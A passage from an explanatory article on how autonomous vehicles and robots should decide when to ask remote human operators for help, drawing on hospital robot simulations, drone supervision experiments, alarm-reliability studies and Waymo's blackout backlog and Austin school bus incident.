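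### Fewer requests or better-chosen ones

A rule that makes vehicles ask for help less often may improve results by removing the least useful requests or by reducing the workload of the people who answer. A quota is enough to reduce the number of requests, but choosing which ones to remove requires a model of when people can help.

*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, November 2026) separated the two effects in a simulation using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. Two delivery robots could take over some deliveries from human transporters, but people still had to load each robot, receive its cargo and sometimes clean it, so every robot delivery was also a series of requests for help.

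Siwek and Świetlicka tested several rules for dispatching robots. The first used a forecast of how this help would occupy the staff before a robot was sent out. The second used the same forecast but left out the staff's time. They also tested the second rule capped at the number of robots the first sent out, and a rule that sent out about that number at random. They then added a gate to the forecasting rule that held a robot back unless idle workers could load it and receive its cargo.

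| Rule | Requests served by robots | Calls to staff per day | Robots sent when no transporter was idle | Average lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transport only | 0% | 0 | n/a | 0.968 |
| Forecast with gate | 0.40% | 3.6 | 21% | 0.994 |
| Forecast includes staff time | 0.74% | 6.5 | 46% | 1.081 |
| Random, similar number | 0.77% | 6.7 | 18% | 1.121 |
| Forecast omits staff time, similar number | 0.73% | 6.8 | 59% | 1.170 |
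| Forecast omits staff time | 1.89% | 16.5 | 27% | 1.244 |

Lateness is measured in minutes per request, with urgent specimens counted four times. The shares of robots sent when no transporter was idle are given only for the set-ups in which transporters helped the robots.

Including staff time in the forecast cut average lateness by 0.163, from 1.244 to 1.081. The random rule did almost as well with a similar number of robot deliveries. After correcting for the small difference in the number of deliveries, Siwek and Świetlicka estimate that the forecast's choices reduced lateness by only 0.026, which could be due to chance. This comparison suggests that the forecast helped by sending out fewer robots.

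By comparison with the other forecast, however, better choices account for about 55% of the improvement. When the rule that left out staff time was limited to the same number of deliveries, it did worse than random selection, and 0.090 worse than the full forecast. The rule tended to give robots urgent specimens when the transporters were busy, because it predicted that a robot would save time. The robot then had to wait for the same busy transporters. Where transporters provided the help, more than nine in ten of these deliveries were late.

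Both results are sound, but they apply to different hospitals. A hospital that sends out robots more or less at random could get most of the benefit from a quota, while one that already uses a forecast that leaves out staff time would gain a good deal from adding it. Even with the better forecast, robots were often sent out when nobody was free to help, because they were used when the queue of deliveries was long. Long queues also kept the transporters busy, so requests for help arrived at the worst moments even with only two robots.

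The gate nearly halved the number of calls and reduced lateness further, again mostly because fewer robots went out, but it still did slightly worse than human transport alone. When the simulated hospital had fewer transporters, the robots fell further behind human transport because they needed help from the same people. These results depend on assumed handling times and one hospital's records. A robotaxi, which needs help on only some trips, may well do better, but its company can test any new rule for asking in the same way, by comparing it with a random reduction of the same size.

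The value of forecasting also depended on how current the information was. When reports about the staff were ten minutes old, decisions based on the full forecast were no better than those based on the forecast that left out staff time. In the invented blackout, almost 300 cars could join the queue in ten minutes.

### Weighing the remedies

Sharing information across the fleet makes many of the questions unnecessary. Since the blackout, Waymo has added a way to mark regions without power, which gives its cars more context and should reduce their requests about dead signals. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. If the marking let cars in the invented fleet resolve three out of four questions on their own, each car would ask once an hour, the operators would be busy 75% of the time, and the long queue would not form.

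This is the most efficient remedy for causes the company has foreseen, but it helps less with unforeseen ones because the software must be able to interpret the marking. A wrong marking could also mislead every car in the region, leading them to make errors instead of asking for help. The marking should therefore lower the evidence a car needs to treat a signal as dead, without making the car less careful about cross traffic.

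One answer could also serve several cars. A resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. An operator who confirmed for one of them that the signal was dead could have confirmed it for all five. If every answer in the invented fleet served five cars, ten operators could settle 6,000 requests an hour, well above the 3,600 that 900 moving cars would send. Sharing answers works for facts that stay true for a while, but not for permission to cross, which depends on the traffic around one car at one moment. A mistaken group answer would also affect all five cars.

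Extra operators can handle unforeseen surges, but keeping them ready is expensive. The invented fleet would need 30 operators just to keep up and about 34 to leave some slack. On a normal day, those 34 would be busy only 11% of the time. Sharing operators between cities is cheaper, as long as the cities don't have emergencies on the same day. Waymo's agents already answer requests from a common pool.

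A shortage of agents probably doesn't fully explain the San Francisco backlog. At 30 seconds a request, the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026 could answer about 8,400 requests an hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, that many agents could have handled them in about 50 minutes. The requests may have come in a much shorter burst or taken longer than 30 seconds each, or only a few agents may have been free and certified to answer them. In the last case, better assignment of requests would help, as Smith suspected. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system, but according to SFCTA, it would not disclose its ratio of operators to cars or when its capacity would increase.

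Another remedy is a threshold that rises with the queue, so that when operators are busy, cars ask only about the decisions they are least certain about. This works without advance knowledge of what will cause a queue, but every car needs an up-to-date figure for the wait. If all the cars respond to the same figure at once, they may all stop asking until the queue clears, then all start again. A central controller could avoid this by raising the threshold gradually.

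A rising threshold also makes cars act alone more often during an emergency, when pedestrians may be walking in the dark and the software may be least reliable. The harm from an error could rise along with the harm from waiting, which would weaken the argument for acting alone. The threshold should therefore rise freely only where there is good evidence that the car can answer the question, such as whether a signal is dead. A car facing a police officer's hand signals should still ask for help and go near the front of the queue.

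Giving cars a better place to wait would make every other remedy less urgent. If waiting costs 20 cents a minute at the kerb instead of $2 a minute in an intersection, a half-hour wait costs $6, and the car's threshold for asking rises only from 3% to 3.6%. Pulling over protects the public even when the company has misjudged the cause, the number of requests and the number of operators, but the car has to do it before reaching the intersection, which isn't always possible in heavy traffic.

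The hypothetical fleet also supports Koopman's argument for suspending service early. Once the queue has formed, only about 300 cars can keep moving, however many are on the road. If the company parked the other 600 at the start, it would lose almost no driving and would keep them out of intersections. About 380 cars are waiting after the first 15 minutes, so the company would have to act within minutes of the surge. Waymo's new alert is therefore useful only if somebody is authorized to park cars as soon as it sounds.

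Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Smart Cities Dive, co-wrote a paper proposing that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. These exercises could test whether a company parks its cars in time and whether its hotline still works during a surge. They should include at least one cause for which the company has no marking, because the next surge may not come from a power cut.

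## What too many and too few requests do to the operator

Real operators are less consistent than those in the invented blackout, who answered every request in 30 seconds, however many they had already dealt with. A stream of needless questions can make people slower and less careful, and long periods without requests let their attention drift. Either can change h, the operator's chance of a wrong answer, but the asking threshold has so far been set as if h did not depend on how often a vehicle asks.

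### What an interruption costs

An interruption takes longer than the answer, because the operator has to go back to the earlier task and find out what has changed. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested how much people miss. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, they had to go to the next room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. Without an aid, they detected 75% of the critical events on their return. With a display that replayed what had happened, they detected 90%. The nine students were split among three versions of the display, so the gap could be due to chance.

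When only one response made sense, however, people with the replay tended to recover more slowly, perhaps because they looked through its timeline of events before acting. Several found the timeline cluttered, and they relied on its entries about threats and targets. A fleet's screen could therefore list only the changes that affect the operator's next decision.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes similar losses when operators switch between vehicles. They lose their orientation and respond more slowly and less accurately than when they do one type of task. In the paper's own tests, an experienced military operator could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could manage the missions and payloads of only three.

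In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. They doubt that anyone could monitor other vehicles during an intervention that long. An operator working without a pause could complete only about 22 such interventions an hour.

How much of this applies to a robotaxi company depends on what its operators do between requests. A Waymo agent doesn't watch any car until a request arrives, so they have no other car to lose track of. But they start each request knowing nothing about the scene, so being able to rewind the video matters. A Zoox operator also monitors the fleet, so they have to understand the new scene and then catch up on the other cars.

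### Choosing the moment to ask

Daniel McFarlane distinguished four ways a computer can time an interruption. With immediate interruption, the person must attend to the message at once. With negotiated interruption, the computer signals that it has a message, and the person decides when to deal with it. With mediated interruption, a separate program estimates when the person is free and holds the message until then. With scheduled interruption, messages arrive at times fixed in advance. In an experiment he published in 2002, negotiated interruption worked best in most respects, but immediate interruption was better when a prompt response mattered.

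When an unmanned vehicle should interrupt its operator depends largely on what it can safely do while it waits. A survey boat that can loiter safely can let its operator finish another job first, but a car stopped in a live traffic lane can't wait. Waymo uses a form of mediation, sending each request to an available agent.

Mediation can go wrong if the program holds back requests because everyone is busy. Nickerson and Skiena point out that the complicated situations that overload people are also the ones where human judgement is most valuable, so a machine designed to spare an overloaded operator may decide alone in those situations.

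They also show how a dispatcher could schedule help. In their example, several cars drive well on ordinary roads but need a remote driver in traffic circles. If the dispatcher spaces the cars so that no two are in a circle at once, one operator can drive each one through in turn. Finding the best spacing becomes very hard when many cars take different routes, and the plan fails if traffic bunches the cars together. If the cars can pull over, each can wait outside the circle until the operator is free.

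The operator also needs time to understand the scene before taking control. If that takes 15 seconds, a car travelling at 30 mph has to request help about 200 metres before the circle.

### Why rare problems produce mostly needless requests

Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 need help. Its software catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The number of requests is

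0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59

Only 9.5 of the 59 requests, or 16%, are useful. Although the software is right 95% of the time, most of its requests are needless because decisions that don't need help outnumber those that do by 99 to 1.

At the earlier prices, the 59 questions cost $590 and could prevent errors costing up to $9,500, so they may still be worth asking. But this assumes that the operator examines the last question as carefully as the first, and experiments with alarms suggest that people don't.

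In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had people work on a main task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering fewer alarms when fewer were genuine.

An operator who carefully checked a random 16% of the car's requests would catch about 1.5 of the 9.5 real problems. If engineers made the software stricter about when to ask, so that it caught only 80% of problems but wrongly flagged just 1% of the other decisions, the car would make about 18 requests, 45% of them useful. An operator who matched that rate by carefully checking a random 45% of requests would catch 3.6 problems, more than twice as many, even though the software would miss more. The example exaggerates the effect,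 since an operator can usually see some of the scene before deciding how closely to look, but it shows why engineers should test the software and the operator together.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared automation that gave false alarms with automation that missed problems. False alarms hurt overall performance more. They made people less ready to respond to an alarm and less willing to rely on the system when it was silent, while misses seemed to affect only their willingness to rely on it. Needless requests could therefore lead an operator to keep checking vehicles that haven't asked for help, which uses up the attention that requests are supposed to save.

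People don't always become careless, however. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues studied records from US air traffic control centres. Close to half of the alerts were false, but they found no evidence that this made controllers ignore genuine ones. Controllers follow the traffic continuously and can judge an alert against what they already know, whereas a remote operator who first sees a scene when the request arrives has less information to judge it by.

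If needless questions raise the operator's error rate, h, from 2% to 6%, the asking threshold in the $1,000 example rises from 3% to 7%. A company that measured h during a quiet trial would set the threshold too low for a busy fleet.

### The planner that prompted every 30 seconds

Researchers at MIT directly tested different rates of prompting the operator. One person supervised two drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone in simulation. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones once the operator approved. An automated planner scheduled the work. When it had a better plan, a button turned green and a sound played, and the operator could accept the plan, change it or keep the old one. Each prompt was a confirmation check, but the vehicles kept following the last approved plan instead of waiting for an answer.

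Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, used a planner that could produce a new plan about every 10 seconds, but they let it prompt participants only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each participant completed one 10-minute session at each pace, in varying order, with about 20, 13 or 5 prompts per session. The paper lists 31 participants, while Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a thesis from the same laboratory, lists 33.

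In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) reported that rapid replanning raised workload and led to poorer results. In surveys after the sessions, about 35% of participants said they were frustrated with the planner.

Only nine of the 31 operators kept to the prompted pace. The other 22 ignored the prompts some or most of the time. Those who forced rapid replans of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

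The nine who followed the prompts performed significantly better than the rest. They changed about 30% of the plans rather than simply approving whatever appeared. But following the prompts may not have caused their success, because participants chose whether to do so. The nine also had more video game experience than average and no military experience.

To see what these nine people contributed, the researchers had another operator accept every plan almost instantly, without changing any or adding searches. Compared with that operator, the nine found over 20% more targets at every pace of prompting, and up to 50% more. They also searched up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every 120 seconds. The nine made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked targets or how many hostile ones they destroyed.

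This difference between tasks may be more useful to a designer than any of the three intervals. A planner that prompted the operator about where to search, but scheduled tracking on its own, could prompt less often with little loss in performance. The size of the improvement also matters. Cummings and colleagues note that such planners count a new plan as better even if the gain is only 1%, although a person might consider the old one good enough.

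The evidence on pace is weaker. The nine searched less area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120, and did about equally well at 45 and 120. But the effect of pace was not significant in the overall tests. The nine were busy 44% of the time on average, and this did not differ significantly between paces. Faster prompting did raise workload in the full group. The extra workload may have fallen mainly on people who resisted the prompts, or nine people may have been too few to reveal it.

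### Letting operators set the pace

In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people could use a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or could switch prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, one starting with the interval at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120.

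| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Mean interval over the session | Median interval over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The intervals exclude the 10 sessions in which someone switched prompts off. On average, people lengthened the two short intervals and shortened the long one, but stayed fairly close to the interval they started with. A company that lets operators limit their own requests therefore still has to choose the default carefully.

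Sessions that started with 30 seconds between prompts had the worst results for finding and tracking targets. In sessions that started at 45 seconds, people destroyed the largest number of hostile targets. People opened the planner's new plans at about the same average rate whichever interval they started with, so the prompts may have caused some of the poorer results by distracting people who didn't act on them.

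Workload no longer differed between the starting intervals, which Clare and colleagues attribute to the dial, but the dial did not improve performance overall. The good results at 45 seconds come from a setup in which one person handled four vehicles in a short, busy mission, so they are weak evidence for how often a robotaxi or a survey boat should ask for help.

### When the vehicles hardly ask at all

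Even the participants who followed the prompts opened new plans before the full 120 seconds had passed, which made the researchers wonder what people would do on a much quieter mission.

During long quiet periods, operators can lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Porat and colleagues also list complacency and fading skills among the harms of extensive automation to operators. Psychologists disagree about why attention declines, and Wohleber (2019) describes two explanations in *Vigilance and Automation*. Peter Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tests, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Joel Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns operators into monitors, which makes lapses more likely however good the display is. A better display could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if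 Warm is right, operators need to spend less time monitoring, which would be possible with vehicles that reliably ask for help.

Hart's thesis reports a four-hour version of the MIT experiment, which Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues later published in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). The vehicles moved at a tenth of their earlier speed, and only one target appeared each hour. The planner prompted participants every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines and internet access while cameras recorded them. Of the 39 people tested, 30 provided complete data.

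The mission required the operators to be busy only 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were actually busy 11.4% of the time, because they kept opening new plans, adding searches and editing targets. The group with the most prompts had more required work than the other two, but total activity was about the same in all three because operators who were prompted less did more work on their own initiative.

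Hart found that operators who made more work for themselves did better at finding and destroying targets but hindered the automation's tracking. An operator with no requests to answer may therefore start to interfere with vehicles that are doing well.

Participants spent 34% of the time attending to the screen, 22% dividing their attention between the screen and something else, and 44% distracted. Their focused attention declined over the four hours. People who paid more attention generally did better, but the second-best performer did almost as well as the best while switching regularly between the mission and other things. Cummings and colleagues report that this person was distracted for almost a third of the time, while another paper from the same laboratory gives about 45%. With targets an hour apart, someone could look away for long periods and miss nothing, but this would be much riskier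 with vehicles on a road.

### How busy should an operator be?

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time spent on requests and other tasks. Many researchers expect operators to perform best at moderate utilisation and worse when it is very low or very high. They often cite the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, which originally concerned arousal and was later extended to workload.

The low end of that curve remains uncertain. Hart intended the three groups to be busy 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, but they all ended up about equally busy, so the experiment could neither confirm nor refute a decline at low workload. Compared with the earlier 10-minute sessions, people on the long mission did better in some respects and worse in others.

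More evidence shows harm from too many requests than from too few. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) had people send two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles into a maze to collect objects. People scored a point for each object and lost one for each vehicle still inside when time ran out. Scores were best with four to six vehicles. With eight, people could have left the extra ones unused, but many sent in more than they could manage and then tried to rescue them in the last minute. A visual alert showed which vehicles needed attention, but not which to help first or when to stop sending more.

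The upper limit most often given for operator utilisation is 70%. Cummings, How and colleagues support it with a 1978 queueing-theory analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and a later chapter by Cummings and Carl Nehme on modelling workload. Their own experiment couldn't test the limit because the nine operators were busy only 44% of the time. Utilisation in these studies also excludes monitoring, so two operators could both score 60% even if one rested between tasks and the other watched eight vehicles.

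Queueing is another reason to limit requests. If requests reach one operator at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is about 2.3 times the average answer time when the operator is busy 70% of the time, and nine times when the operator is busy 90% of the time. The wait rises steadily between those points, with no sudden change at 70%. A drone that can hover for ten minutes can wait longer for an answer than a car in an intersection, so its operator can be busier. A pool of operators can also run closer to capacity than one person.

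Utilisation of 70% is a reasonable warning level for one person managing several vehicles, but the evidence doesn't justify using it as a staffing target. A company would do better to measure the utilisation at which its own operators start to answer more slowly or make more mistakes.

### Asking with the operator's trust in mind

Utilisation shows how busy operators are but not whether they will let a vehicle do its work. In the grocery-shelf experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues designed a robot that took this into account when deciding whether to ask. The robot can't observe trust, so the model treats it as either high or low and keeps a running probability, b, that it is high. After each object, the robot updates that probability:

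new b = b × P(high trust stays high) + (1 − b) × P(low trust becomes high)

Both chances on the right depend on how difficult the object was, what the robot did and how the attempt turned out. The researchers estimated them from people's behaviour in the first experiment.

A hypothetical example shows how the supervisor's trust can change whether a robot should ask for help. The robot would fail to collect a difficult object 25% of the time. It gains 3 points for a success and loses 4 for a failure, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 1.25 points on average, more than the 1 point for asking. But the robot scores nothing if the supervisor interrupts. Suppose the supervisor interrupts 10% of the time when trust is high and 40% when it is low, and b, the probability that trust is high, is 0.6. The chance of an interruption is then 22%, which lowers the average value of an attempt to 0.98 points,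 so the robot should ask.

If the robot had just succeeded with another object, b might have risen to 0.69. The chance of an interruption would then be about 19% and an attempt would be worth 1.01, so the robot should go ahead, even though its skill is the same in both cases. The full policy also accounts for how each choice affects later trust.

The method suits work in which a person watches the machine and can step in, such as supervising a convoy or a small group of drones. It offers less to a company whose operators see a car only after it asks for help, because those operators have few chances to interrupt. The aim should be trust that matches the vehicle's ability, since Mangalindan and colleagues warn that too much trust leads people to misuse a system. Better requests may not change trust much. In CSIRO's outdoor trial, the learned policy lowered workload without a clear effect on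 trust.

### Questions the vehicle doesn't need answered

If operators lose focus when nothing happens, a designer might have the vehicles ask extra questions to keep them alert. Hart's results offer some support for this, since people who paid more attention performed better and people without enough to do made work for themselves. Answering a harmless question might be a better use of their time than changing a plan unnecessarily. Regular questions would also keep operators in practice.

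The closest test used sounds instead of questions. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, had nine students complete two four-hour missions, one with chimes that became more and less frequent in a regular cycle modelled on the second-best performer in the earlier study. The chimes had no significant effect on workload, attention or performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants were confused when a chime sounded to draw their attention to a screen they were already using.

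These students were a poor group for testing a cure for boredom, because they spent only 12% of the time distracted, compared with 44% in Hart's study, and scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they became bored. The chimes may have helped the most distracted participant, whose attention rose and fell with them. He scored above the group average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without, but his own score was lower with the chimes, possibly because that was his first session. One person's results can't show whether prompts help people who are easily bored.

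Unlike a chime, a question also requires thought, so it might hold attention better. But if the car that made 59 requests added 40 unneeded ones to keep its operator alert, the share of useful requests would fall from 16% to under 10%. Operators who noticed that some questions didn't matter might start to answer all of them carelessly. If the car had to wait for each answer, the unneeded questions would also delay its passengers.

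Vehicles should therefore not send questions whose answers they don't need. They can ask more of the questions they do need answered when operators are free, because an idle operator's time is cheaper. If a question costs $10 at busy times and $2 at quiet ones, the threshold for asking in the $1,000 example falls from 3% to 2.2%. The operator has a reason to take the extra questions seriously, because they concern decisions with a real chance of error.

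A company can also keep idle operators in practice by giving them recorded scenes with known answers, provided that it labels these as exercises and keeps them out of the live queue. It can staff fewer desks at quiet times, so that each operator gets more real requests, and keep others on call for a surge. If there is still little to do, operators could do other work until a request arrives instead of watching vehicles that don't need them. This is safe only if the vehicles reliably detect when they need help, since an operator who is busy with other work is unlikely to notice a vehicle that fails without asking for help.

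## When the human's answer is wrong

An alert operator handling only one request can still answer it wrongly. The threshold formula accounts for this through h, the operator's chance of error. Asking for help is therefore not always the safe choice when a vehicle is uncertain. For example, a Waymo car that asked for help in Austin on 12 January 2026 would have been safer staying where it was.

### A question at a bus stop

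At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car asked an agent in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

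The threshold formula compares asking with acting alone, and this car could have acted alone by staying stopped, with no passenger to delay. Suppose the bus needs another minute to load, waiting costs $2 a minute, and passing the bus illegally counts as a $1,000 error. Asking an operator who is wrong 2% of the time then saves $2 of waiting but adds an expected loss of $20. A realistic figure for endangering children would make the expected loss far larger.

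Cars had also passed school buses without human input. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces an earlier series of violations to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were blocking it. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The update was meant to prioritize staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. In January, the car stayed stopped until it received the human's answer. The "No" may have caused the software to treat the repaired rule as inapplicable, but neither Waymo nor NTSB has explained how the car used the answer.

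School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstated NTSB's account, which was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. The agency has added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

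In November 2026 NHTSA opened its own inquiry into whether the December recall had fixed the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

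### Why the agent might have said "No"

The wording of the prompt is on record, and it asks two questions at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who couldn't see the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen offered no way to say so. The car should respond differently in each case, and in the last one it should wait. NTSB has not reported which meaning the agent intended or what other answers were available, so nobody has shown that the ambiguity caused the mistake.

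An operator may see less than the vehicle does, because a screen shows only some of what the sensors detect. In Austin the light was good, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo car's half of the road. Traffic in the lane beside the bus may have briefly hidden them. It may also have misled the agent, since several drivers were acting as if the bus were not loading. Both explanations are conjecture. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but NTSB's account gives only the order of events.

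The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had received outdated information over a slow connection. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the wrong answer, because at least one car drove past the bus between the question and the answer, and the stop arms were still out afterwards. A frozen picture could have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not reported one.

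Markey's office also asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence. The Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Answering the prompt meant reporting what the agent could see, which takes no knowledge of Texas law. Unfamiliarity with local rules is therefore a weak explanation for the wrong answer, although it could matter a great deal if the agent had to say whether a car was allowed to pass.

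Time pressure and habit remain possible explanations, but there is no direct evidence for either. Waymo scores its agents on both correctness and handling time, and it suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake until the agent has retrained, so agents have reasons both to hurry and to be careful. Habit could be harder to notice. If 19 of every 20 such prompts concerned parked buses with their signals off, an agent who always answered "No" would be right 95% of the time but wrong every time a bus was loading. An average accuracy score would hide this, so a company should score the two kinds of scene separately.

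### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Markey's office collected these one-way figures from the companies, and Waymo has also published its own.

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 (median) |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 (median) |
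| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given |

Because of delays, a remote driver sees the effect of each steering correction late and may overcorrect. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but if it did, its two delays combined would mean that a car at 30 mph travelled about five metres between the camera recording a hazard and the driver's command arriving, even if the driver reacted instantly. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the finding that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice.

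Tesla does allow direct control as a last resort, but only from a standstill and after checking the connection. At its 10 mph cap, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Some risk remains even at low speed. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed a crash report with NHTSA for a Model Y in a collision classified as involving a remote operator.

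Advice is less sensitive to delay because many useful facts stay true for longer than it takes to send them. A lane that road workers have closed will still be closed a second later. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, the extra 100 milliseconds from Waymo's centres abroad lengthen the process by only 2%. The difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds is therefore a poor reason to think one centre's advice is more dangerous than another's, although Markey's office is right that the companies have set their own limits.

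The total time between the image the agent saw and the car's movement matters more. In five seconds, a cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second covers 25 metres. "The lane is closed" can still be true after that delay, but "the road is clear" may not be, so the car has to check again that the road is clear before acting.

### Can a car refuse bad advice?

In their letters to Markey, Aurora and the other companies describe several versions of this check. Motional's cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggests. May Mobility's cars can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Zoox writes that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo says its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions.

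The Austin agent answered a factual question rather than suggesting a path. The lane ahead of the car may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger at a school bus is that a child who is not yet in the road will step into it. Waymo points out in its recall report that the sensors that detect and avoid people keep working as a car passes a bus. This is useful protection, but the law makes drivers stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on someone braking in time.

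In its statement on its independent audits, Waymo (2025) says that its cars do not rely solely on a remote agent's input. The audit of its remote assistance covered training and working practices, which do not show how many wrong answers the cars catch.

A car that is unsure enough to ask also has little basis for overruling the reply. Let q be the car's own probability that the bus has active signals before it asks, and suppose the operator is equally likely to err in either direction. If the operator answers "No", the probability that the signals are active after all is

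q × h / (q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − h))

If h is 2%, a "No" from the agent should lower a car's confidence from 60% to 3%, from 95% to 28%, or from 99% to only 67%. The car that started at 99% should therefore still treat the answer as probably wrong. It might have asked only as an extra safeguard, which is when the ability to reject an answer helps most. The car that started at 60% should accept the answer.

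The car can believe the agent and still wait, because even a small remaining doubt justifies staying still. If there is a 3% chance that the bus's signals are active and an error costs $1,000, driving past has an expected loss of $30, compared with $2 for waiting another minute. If the bus is loading, it will probably soon fold its stop arms and leave. If it hasn't moved after a few minutes, the car has new evidence that the bus is parked and can ask again.

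### Limiting the damage from a wrong answer

A hard safety limit forbids an action whatever the operator replies. For example, if a car estimates more than a 10% chance that a vehicle is a school bus with active signals, it could be barred from passing until it detects that the stop arms have folded. The limit must depend on the estimate the car made before it asked, or a mistaken "No" will lower the estimate and lift the limit. A strict version could leave cars stuck beside a broken-down bus whose lights keep flashing, so there must be a way to release them, such as approval from a senior operator or a visit from roadside staff.

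Asking a second operator is a less rigid safeguard. If two operators are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500 cases. But if half of each operator's errors come from a blurred picture or confusing prompt that both receive, both will be wrong about once in 100. The second operator should therefore see a different view or a differently worded question, and should not see the first answer. Doing this for every request would double the number of answers operators give, but if only 5% of requests were serious enough to need it, the number would rise by about 5%.

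The second opinion can come from data instead of a person. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. A car could also use that data to check a human's answer. If the tracker shows a bus at a scheduled stop at 7:55 on a school morning, the car should be reluctant to accept an answer that the bus's signals are off.

Asking for an observation instead of permission lets the software apply the traffic law, so the operator doesn't need to know the local rules. The Austin prompt partly did this, but it combined two observations in one question, and a single wrong word was enough to release the car. The software could instead ask separately what kind of vehicle it was, whether red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, with a "can't tell" option for each. It could then compare each answer with the car's own evidence. Three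 questions might take the operator a few more seconds, but that delay matters little when the car is stationary and empty.

A company could also give more weight to operators with better records. If the car's initial estimate is a 60% chance that the signals are active, a "No" from an operator who is wrong 1% of the time lowers it to 1.5%, compared with 7.3% for an operator who is wrong 5% of the time. These error rates are hard to measure for rare scenes. An operator who has answered 50 school bus prompts without a mistake could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%, by the usual 95% bound. Tests on recorded scenes would produce evidence faster, though people may look more carefully when they know they are being tested.

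### Who should be answering

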